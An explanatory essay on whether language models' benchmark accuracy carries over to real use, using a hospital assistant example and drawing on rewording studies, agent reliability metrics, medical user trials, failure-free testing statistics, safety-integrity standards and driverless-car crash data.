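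In the earlier kidney-failure example, the model's 95% score came from 40% accuracy on the 5% of items about kidney failure and 98% accuracy on the rest. On a ward where 20% of the questions concern kidney failure, its accuracy would be about 86% (0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 40%). A hospital that weighted scores by subject would miss this drop because all of these questions count as clinical.

The hospital could make kidney failure a separate subject and give it a weight of 20%. But the benchmark has only about 13 such items, too few for a precise score. Dividing them further, by drug or by the patient's age, would leave fewer items in each group and eventually none. Zhao writes, "Weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions." For example, if the benchmark always states the patient's body weight but nurses often leave it out, the benchmark has no items like the nurses' incomplete questions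 to weight more heavily.

Musa faced a simpler version of this problem. Within each operation, testers grouped inputs that the software should process in the same way, such as all forwarding numbers in the local calling area, and tested one example from each group. Zhao gives the example of a calculator that ignores spaces, so one way of typing a sum can stand for the others. A language model, however, may give different answers to two wordings of a question that mean the same to a nurse. Zhao therefore proposes a second set of weights within each kind of demand, based on how often users choose each phrasing.

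### Estimating a profile that changes

Musa thought that software teams could usually get the numbers for an operational profile from an earlier release or a similar product. For a new product, they could use the business case, which has to estimate how much people will use each function. Musa also argued that a profile with errors is far better than none. This is plausible for a weighted average, because small errors in the weights change the total only slightly. If a team assigns 10% of demand to the wrong subject, and that subject's score differs from the right one's by 6 points, the total is off by only 0.6 points.

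Experience with ordinary software gives some reason for caution. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), from Bell Labs, describes a large industrial system whose reliability in trials with users differed from engineers' predictions, and attributes the gap to differences in the operational profile. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors in Operational Profile* reports that errors in reliability estimates did not grow in proportion to errors in the profile.

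The study used randomly generated graphs instead of real programs, and its models forecast reliability from failures during testing. Its result therefore doesn't carry over to a weighted average of subject scores, where the error is proportional to the error in the weights. The chance of a long run without failure is more sensitive to errors in the weights, because small changes in accuracy compound over the run.

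When a program's use changes, engineers can sometimes adjust an old reliability result instead of testing again. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) recalculates a worst-case bound from changes in how often each segment of the program's code runs, and in some cases finds a bound that holds for any pattern of use. A language model has no obvious counterpart to these segments, because it runs much the same calculations whatever the question is about. The hospital's nearest equivalent to a bound for any pattern of use is the lowest subject score, which is a bound only for the subjects and kinds of question that the test covered.

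The hospital could estimate the shares of its common subjects fairly easily. In a random sample of 1,000 logged questions, a subject with a true share of 5% would usually make up between about 3.6% and 6.4% of the sample. But a kind of question that makes up one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. Missing it would hardly affect the average, but it could matter a great deal if the question concerned a poisoning. Zhao suggests collecting more examples of rare but serious requests, then correcting the estimate because they are over-represented.

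In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights of individual benchmark items until the scores rank models in the same order as a set of preferences between pairs of models. In experiments with 4,576 models and six benchmarks, the new weights also ranked models that weren't used to set them. This could help the hospital choose which assistant to try, but the weights don't estimate shares of demand, so the score doesn't estimate how often the assistant will be right.

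Because demand changes over time, Zhao recommends dating each operational profile, checking whether it predicts later failures, and deciding in advance which changes will require a new assessment. Where the shares are uncertain, the analyst can use a range of plausible profiles. Zhao offers these as a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested them together on a real service. But the hospital could start with a simple range. If it knew only that 5% to 20% of its questions were about kidney failure, and the model's accuracies from the earlier example held, it should expect 10 to 27 wrong answers a day.

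## Does a correct test answer carry over to repeated use and real users?

A subject score is based on one answer to one wording of each question. On the wards, different nurses ask the same thing in different words on different days, then decide what to do with the reply. The assistant's 95% score will carry over to the wards only if its answers stay as accurate when questions are reworded or repeated, and if staff use them well.

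### The same question in other words

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured how much a correct answer depends on the question's wording. They took questions from six benchmarks, including 634 from MMLU, and asked a language model to reword each one without changing its meaning. Other models then rejected rewordings that changed the meaning. This left about seven wordings for a typical MMLU question, and 20 language models answered all of them.

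The researchers define a question's accessibility as the share of its tested wordings that a model answers correctly. A model with a score of 1 answers every wording correctly, a score of 0 means it answers none correctly, and anything in between means the result depends on the wording. The figures below are medians across models, so the last three columns don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Benchmark | Accuracy in original wording | Always right | Sometimes right | Never right |
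|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 55.0% | 23.4% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 23.5% | 15.9% |

Whether the median model answered correctly depended on the wording for 37% of MMLU questions. On 11% of them, its result in the original wording was the opposite of its result in most wordings. Yet six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family had almost the same average accuracy on MMLU's original wordings (70.1%) as across all wordings (70.7%). A hospital could therefore have a good estimate of a model's average accuracy and still not know which questions it could safely leave to the model.

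The 37% is probably too high for a leading model. None of the strongest models of late 2026 were tested, and the median accuracy was 70.6%, far below the 92.4% at the top of the MMLU table. GSM8K is a better guide to a model that scores 95%. On that benchmark, the typical model answered only about four in five questions correctly under every wording.

Some of the rewordings may also have been faulty. Human checkers agreed with the automatic screening on 97% to 98% of the pairs they saw, but none of those pairs came from MMLU. If 2.5% of accepted rewordings changed the meaning, about one question in seven would have at least one bad rewording among six. That could account for some of the 37%, though surely not most of it, since a bad rewording doesn't always change the result. On the other hand, the rewordings were fluent and complete, whereas a nurse's question may contain typing errors and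 ward abbreviations.

A model can also score higher on a benchmark's published wording than on rewordings of the same questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, an earlier study of 13 models, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that every model's GSM8K score dropped by 3.3 to 6.4 points when averaged over rewordings. The models may have seen the original questions in training, or the rewordings may have been less clear. The later study found no such drop on MMLU, so the hospital shouldn't assume that rewording always lowers the average.

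### Equal averages, different assistants

Suppose the hospital compares two assistants that are both right 95% of the time, averaged over questions and wordings. Assistant A gets 95% of questions right in every wording and the other 5% wrong in every wording. Assistant B gets 90% of questions right in every wording and the other 10% right in half of the possible wordings. Now suppose five nurses independently ask the same question, each in different words.

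| Assistant | All five answers right | At least one answer right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% |
| B | 90.3% | 99.7% |

Faghih and colleagues call these two quantities Reliable@5 and Access@5. Reliable@5 is the average of *a*⁵ over all questions, and Access@5 is the average of 1 − (1 − *a*)⁵, where *a* is the accessibility of a question. Assistant A is better if every nurse needs a right answer, while Assistant B is better if someone can recognize the right answer when it appears, as a programmer can by running the code.

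Nurses could also catch assistant B's errors more easily than assistant A's. Asking twice in different words would expose half of assistant B's unstable questions, because the answers would disagree. Assistant A would repeat its wrong answers, so asking twice would never expose them and might make a nurse trust them more.

Real models differ in this way too. The two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of 118 pairs with nearly equal average accessibility. In the most extreme case, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B scored 10 points higher than LLaMA-3.1 8B on answering all five wordings of an MMLU question correctly, but 9.3 points lower on answering at least one correctly.

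Accuracy is still a useful guide to which models are dependable. Across all the models, it produced much the same ranking as the share of always-right questions, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83 to 0.93 depending on the benchmark. A tau of 0.83 means that the two rankings agree on roughly 91% of model pairs. But agreement is easy when one model is far better than another. Among 164 pairs with accuracies within 3 points of each other, pooled from five benchmarks, the more accurate model had *fewer* always-right questions in 40 pairs, or 24%. The difference was statistically significant in only 16 of those 40, so chance may explain many of the reversals. Leading models tend to have close scores, so a small lead in accuracy gives a hospital choosing among them little reason to expect steadier answers.

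Rerunning a benchmark with the same wording misses much of the variation that users introduce by phrasing questions differently. Faghih and colleagues had four models answer each question in seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question were more likely to differ in correctness when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, they differed 17.2% of the time when the wording changed and 6.6% when it stayed the same.

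Product updates can change this stability without changing the headline score much. When the researchers turned on reasoning mode in the six Qwen3 models, average MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points, but the share of questions the models always got right fell by 10.9 points. For Qwen3 8B, accuracy rose by 6.2 points while that share fell by 4.4. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GSM8K, so these results are a reason to retest after an update, but not to avoid reasoning models.

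### Repetition and self-knowledge in agents

A longer task gives a model more chances to behave differently from one day to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and defined twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics record |
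|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a combined score |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

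The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of them. The agents did each task five times under identical conditions. They also worked from reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with tools that failed a fifth of the time.

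Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some repeated attempts, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled broken tools well but handled reworded instructions less well, which is worrying for a service whose users all write differently.

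The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from 2026, so the problem also affects recent models. It is not yet known whether it persists in even newer ones, such as Claude Fable 5.1.

But the study's reliability score is not the probability of working without failure. For a task that an agent completes with probability *p*, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36, while an agent that always succeeds and an agent that always fails both get 1.

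Consistency can therefore fall when an agent improves. Imagine an agent that always completes 60 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 40. Its accuracy is 60% and its consistency is a perfect 1. After an update, it also completes the other 40 half the time. Accuracy rises to 80% and consistency drops to 0.6, although the agent hasn't got worse at any task. The slow progress on Rabanser and colleagues' reliability score shows that higher accuracy hasn't made agents' behaviour much steadier. Because they deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, agents may have made faster progress in working without failure than the score suggests.

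Their results on predictability matter more to the hospital, because an assistant that could identify the questions it was likely to get wrong could send them to a pharmacist. Recent models' stated confidence is noticeably better calibrated than that of earlier models. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

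Good calibration alone wouldn't help the pharmacist. If the assistant reported 95% confidence in every answer and was right 95% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't show which ten of the day's 200 answers were wrong. It would still get 0.95 out of 1 on the combined score, the only one of the three predictability metrics that counts toward overall reliability.

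The hospital's assistant also has an easier task than these agents, since most questions need a single answer and no tools. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable, because a person who reviews the output can catch mistakes before they do harm. Nurses on the wards would provide that protection if they can tell good answers from bad ones.

### When members of the public use the model

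In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with a capable model's help. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about everyday health problems. Each participant had to choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

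The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and mostly used search engines or trusted websites. Each group supplied 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

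The conversations show where the models' advantage disappeared:

| Stage | A relevant condition appears |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Somewhere in the conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from what people told the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also contributed. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

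The rest of the loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out the right conditions than if they had chosen at random from the model's suggestions.

The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates the practical harm. A short list of conditions is less likely to include a relevant one, and some participants may have written down only one condition although they had considered others. Choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient, and the gap there was much smaller, partly because the models weren't very good at it either. Participants were also paid a small amount to imagine an illness, and the models date from 2024. None of this explains the comparison with the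 control group, which did the same task for the same money without a chatbot and apparently gave better answers.

Nurses know more medicine than the average participant, but that may not be enough for them to use a language model well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

### Studies in which users did better

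*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a more recent trial, in which 68 medical students worked through written cases. Students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis and none of the others did.

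The students had some training in recognizing which details matter, and their cases were hard enough that help could make a big difference. The Oxford participants faced common conditions that they could look up on a good website. This contrast suggests that the benefit depends on who uses the model and what they could do without it. An AI assistant in a hospital might help a new nurse with an unfamiliar drug but not help an experienced pharmacist.

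The assistant's design also affects its accuracy. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit app users discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of an AI agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four asked follow-up questions before offering possible diagnoses. The versions that asked questions were 27.57% more accurate on average. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists of likely diagnoses than the agent did.

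This addresses the first weakness in the Oxford conversations, missing information, but not the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the agent's diagnoses and not what people did afterwards. They also took the correct answers from participants' reports of what a doctor had told them, and only 1,228 participants provided one.

In a smaller Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions but kept the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same. To prepare for a doctor's appointment, 802 US adults used either an ordinary chatbot or an agent that gathered background, explained what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor. Afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the agent felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the chatbot.

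Two products built on one model have the same accuracy profile, so the profile could not have predicted this difference. In the study, clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with how participants felt about them, so neither measure could replace the other. A hospital that collected only satisfaction scores from its nurses might learn little about the quality of the advice.

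The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the agent was better than preparing with pen and paper. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu discusses a trial by Tao and colleagues (2026) that did include such a group. They assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot, which took their history and wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own. This is good evidence that a chatbot can save time in a real clinic, but shorter consultations aren't necessarily more accurate.

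### Medical tests built around conversations

Benchmark designers have tried to capture some of this without recruiting people. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades models' replies in health conversations against criteria written by doctors, and Stanford's MedHELM extends testing to work such as writing clinical notes and explaining results to patients. Both are much closer to hospital work than a licensing exam is. But their inputs are fixed, so they can't show what a nurse would leave out or how she would react to the reply.

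*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls part of the problem the preformulation gap. Most medical tests begin after someone has already turned a patient's experience into an orderly account, and producing that account is a large part of a doctor's job. In one classic study of 80 new patients, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66. A model tested on a well-written case doesn't have to obtain that history.

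Even small changes in how symptoms are described can change a model's recommendation. According to the same work, researchers who tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health found that in borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms. Most of the changes were toward less urgent care. The interval is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6, but even the lower end is a large effect.

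*CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that, in the same test, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in a reply that some of those failures may come from the test itself. If a test's format can change how often a model seems to miss an emergency, the hospital has even less reason to expect a multiple-choice score to carry over to its wards.

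Interactive simulations also require the model to gather information itself. *MentalHospital* (2026) put 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts through simulated psychiatric appointments. The trainees beat the strongest specialized medical model by an average of 27 points across five objective measures. The best language models matched or beat the experts on diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but did worse on professional interviewing. Their weakness was therefore partly in finding out what was wrong with the patient, which is hard to see in a test that supplies the facts.

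However, simulated patients aren't a safe substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their study with a language model playing each participant. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the humans. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions had no relationship to the humans' success, and the relationship was weak for choosing the level of care.

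### Which failures more subjects would reveal

A pharmacy subject would fill the most obvious gap in MMLU's coverage. It would show whether the model lacks basic knowledge of drugs, and separate scores for drug interactions or kidney failure could show where that knowledge is weak. The table lists what the subject would miss if it used ordinary exam questions.

| Failure on the wards | Would a pharmacy exam reveal it? | What would |
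|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know a common drug interaction | Yes, if the exam asks about it | More questions on that topic |
| It answers the textbook wording but not a nurse's | No | Several wordings of each question |
| It gives a different answer the next day | No | Repeated runs |
| It is as confident when wrong as when right | No | A record of its confidence in each answer |
| It doesn't ask for a missing body weight | No | Incomplete questions and follow-up turns |
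| A nurse misreads or ignores a correct answer | No | A trial with staff |

Bean and colleagues ran a test very close to adding the missing subject. They compared each model's score on 236 medical exam questions, chosen to match the conditions in their scenarios, with how well people did using that model. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The study had only ten scenarios, some with as few as six matching questions, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship. But a few more exam subjects seem unlikely to have predicted gaps that large.

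Several of the tests in the table would take little extra work. Faghih and colleagues tried asking half of the questions in two wordings each, which takes no more runs than asking all of them once. The resulting estimates of average accessibility were about as precise as ordinary accuracy on all but the smallest of their benchmarks. On the four largest, the method also gave good estimates of how often a model gets both wordings right. Benchmark developers could report that figure for each subject. The hospital could do the same with its own questions, using wordings that nurses had typed.

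A trial with staff is more expensive, but it is the only test in the table that measures the decisions that reach patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose judging a system by its utility, meaning how much it changes a person's ability to reach a goal. They also propose testing people without the system after a period of use. At the hospital, that test would show whether nurses who rely on the assistant can still find a dose when it is offline.

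Suppose the assistant gives 190 right answers and 10 wrong ones in a day. Nurses spot half of the wrong answers, but they also distrust 3% of the right ones and do something worse instead. That makes about 11 bad decisions, so human review has not reduced the total. At the same 95% accuracy, the assistant helps if these nurses would have made 15 bad decisions with their usual reference books, and does harm if they would have made eight.

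## How much testing would a high reliability claim need?

Suppose the hospital draws test questions at random from its own wards, keeps the nurses' wording and has pharmacists mark the answers. It must still decide how many questions to use, which depends mostly on the highest failure rate it will accept.

The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of questions, so an assistant that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of answering 100 independent questions without a failure. To have a 95% chance of answering all of the hospital's 200 daily questions correctly, it could fail on no more than about one question in 3,900.

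### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose the assistant passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, engineers say they have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column of the table assumes that a pharmacist needs three minutes to mark an answer.

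| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed, all without failure | Marking time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| Below 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,500 hours |

For small failure rates, the number of tests is roughly 3 divided by *p*, so a claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many tests. A perfect score on 100 items, the size of many MMLU subjects, supports only a failure rate below about 3%. (The Wilson interval gave nearly 4%, because it is two-sided and so leaves a smaller chance of error at this end.)

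The hospital could still make the claim after a failure, but it would need more tests. To claim a failure rate below 1%, it would need 473 tests if it allowed one failure and 628 if it allowed two. It should choose the number of tests and allowed failures in advance, because testing until the results look good makes a lucky pass more likely.

An assistant that meets the required reliability can also fail the test through bad luck. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half of the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. So a short test is likely to confirm the claim only if the assistant is much more reliable than the claim requires.

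A claim that the model has a 95% chance of getting through a day without a failure would need about 11,700 failure-free tests to support it, which is 58 days' worth of questions. The ratio is the same for any period, so the same claim about a year would need 58 years' worth.

### What the formula assumes

The formula requires independent tests drawn from the operational profile. If the hospital tests 100 questions in three wordings each, it has fewer than 300 independent tests, because a model that lacks a fact will probably fail on all three wordings.

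The marking also has to be right. If pharmacists overlook one wrong answer in five, 299 apparent successes support a claim that the failure rate is below 1.25%, instead of below 1%. Automatic marking is faster, but its false alarms become a problem at low failure rates. A grader that wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000 would reject about 30 of a perfect assistant's answers in 29,956 tests, and someone would have to review each one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests of ordinary software feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the marking now do more to limit what engineers can claim.

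Finally, the system has to stay the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that evidence may expire when a developer changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow, and that someone must then retest the affected parts. At 200 questions a day, the hospital would need 150 days to collect 29,956 live questions. If the supplier updated the model every three months, the hospital could never collect enough live questions on one version. It could instead rerun stored questions on each new version, provided the supplier hadn't used them to tune the model.

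### One failure in a billion hours

Some requirements are far too strict for such tests to verify. The best-known, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

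The formula gives about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years, for 95% confidence. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, analyzes a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. If a system barely met that target, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

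Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Engineers can use the failures so far to estimate how reliable a program will become, but the last faults are the rarest and take the longest to find. Extrapolating from data on one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar pattern in tests of a real command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold.

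Littlewood and Strigini also reach this result with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, the observer needs to have seen it run for a billion without a failure. A strong prior belief in the program's reliability could make up for less testing, but that belief would need its own evidence. If the target is a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, the observer practically has to believe that the program meets the target before the test begins.

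Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day could meet their target after about 1.3 years of testing, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. The hospital's assistant is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, because engineers could replay a day's questions in minutes. But the pharmacists would still need ten hours to mark the answers.

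### The evidence from driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to cars. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to be compared with those rates at 95% confidence.

| Goal of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
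|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than humans', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like humans' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below humans' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. At the time, Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by themselves. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

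Waymo has since driven about the shortest of these distances for deaths, 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and was already driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in early July. Through June, its cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance.

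This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, and the 275 million miles are enough for a claim about deaths only if nobody died. With one death, the same claim would take about 435 million miles. Showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take decades at the current pace, though showing a larger reduction would take less time. Waymo has also presumably updated its software many times, so the miles come from a series of systems rather than the current one alone.

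*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the general finding. It compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study could cover only Waymo because other operators publish little or no mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

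The results differ by city, much as a model's accuracy differs by subject. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes instead show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two comparisons count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

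Both comparisons leave out freeways. Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, read *Driving to Safety* as requiring only about a million miles to match human crash rates. In a mailing list reply, Thomas (2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*) added that the cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Millions of miles driven in Phoenix are poor evidence of how safely a car would drive on a snowy mountain road.

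Waymo collected most of this evidence after it began carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had recommended something similar, with pilot studies before widespread use and rules that regulators revise as results come in. A hospital could give the assistant to one ward first and have a pharmacist check every answer there before anyone else used it.

### What safety engineers do instead

Engineers who can't test for long enough combine testing with other evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Some functions, such as an emergency shutdown, act only on demand, while others run continuously. The table gives the failure rate that each level must stay below and how much failure-free testing would show it with 95% confidence.

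| Level | Failures per demand | Tests needed | Failures per hour | Running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

If every wrong answer counted as a dangerous failure, the hospital assistant's 5% error rate would fit only the loosest level. But a low failure rate isn't enough to qualify for a SIL. For software, the standard mainly recommends design, review and verification methods, which become stricter at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recommends testing with random demands, most strongly at SIL 4, while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

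Good development methods probably make software more reliable, but nobody knows by how much. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what reliability a developer could claim after following its recommendations. Even if a method has produced ten successful products and no failures, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at only 11/12, or about 92%. That is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and it assumes the new product is just like the old ones.

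Engineers can also use evidence from earlier operation. A supplier might argue that an operating system has already run without failure for enough hours to meet SIL 3. The argument works only if the software is the same version, the earlier use resembles the new use, and users would have noticed and recorded any failure. Millions of conversations with a popular chatbot are weak evidence for the hospital because the public asks different questions, developers keep updating the models, and many wrong answers go unnoticed.

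Bayesian methods can combine such weak evidence with new test results. Suppose the hospital judges that a successful trial elsewhere counts as much as 100 failure-free tests of its own. To claim a failure rate below 1%, it would then need about 200 new tests instead of 299. To claim a rate below 0.01%, it would still need nearly 29,900, so the earlier trial would save it almost no testing.

If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, the remaining 1% could cover anything, including a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could therefore be as high as about 1%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to draw cautious conclusions from such partial confidence. A few successful tests help a lot, because they quickly rule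 out the worst possibilities.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, because the design can't cope with a situation or because people misuse the system. Wrong answers from a language model are usually of this kind. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the risk from the known hazards, then use varied driving and simulation to look for hazards they hadn't thought to test for, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

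Teoh and colleagues describe a crash that shows why this search matters. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise, which dragged them. The crash helped to end Cruise's programme. A list of ordinary traffic situations could easily omit that sequence of events.

The hospital could estimate what share of future questions will be of kinds it hasn't yet seen, using a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. If pharmacists sort 1,000 random questions into kinds, and 20 of those kinds appear only once, the estimate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. It doesn't show which of the unseen questions are dangerous, so the pharmacists would still have to look for those by other means, such as reading incident reports.

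Safety engineers disagree about whether to attach probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini describe colleagues who think doing so wastes resources and invites self-delusion, and who would rather demand better engineering practices. The two authors reply that choosing between practices also requires judging which one makes accidents rarer, and that a calculation showing weak grounds for confidence is itself useful. Their reply seems right for the hospital, which has to decide how many wrong answers it can tolerate whichever practices its supplier follows.

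### When a few hundred tests are enough

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Many uses of language models don't need higher levels. If the assistant drafts handover notes that a nurse rewrites, or suggests which guideline to open, an occasional mistake wastes only a little time. Modest reliability can even improve safety where people often fail. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine might reduce the risk to patients.

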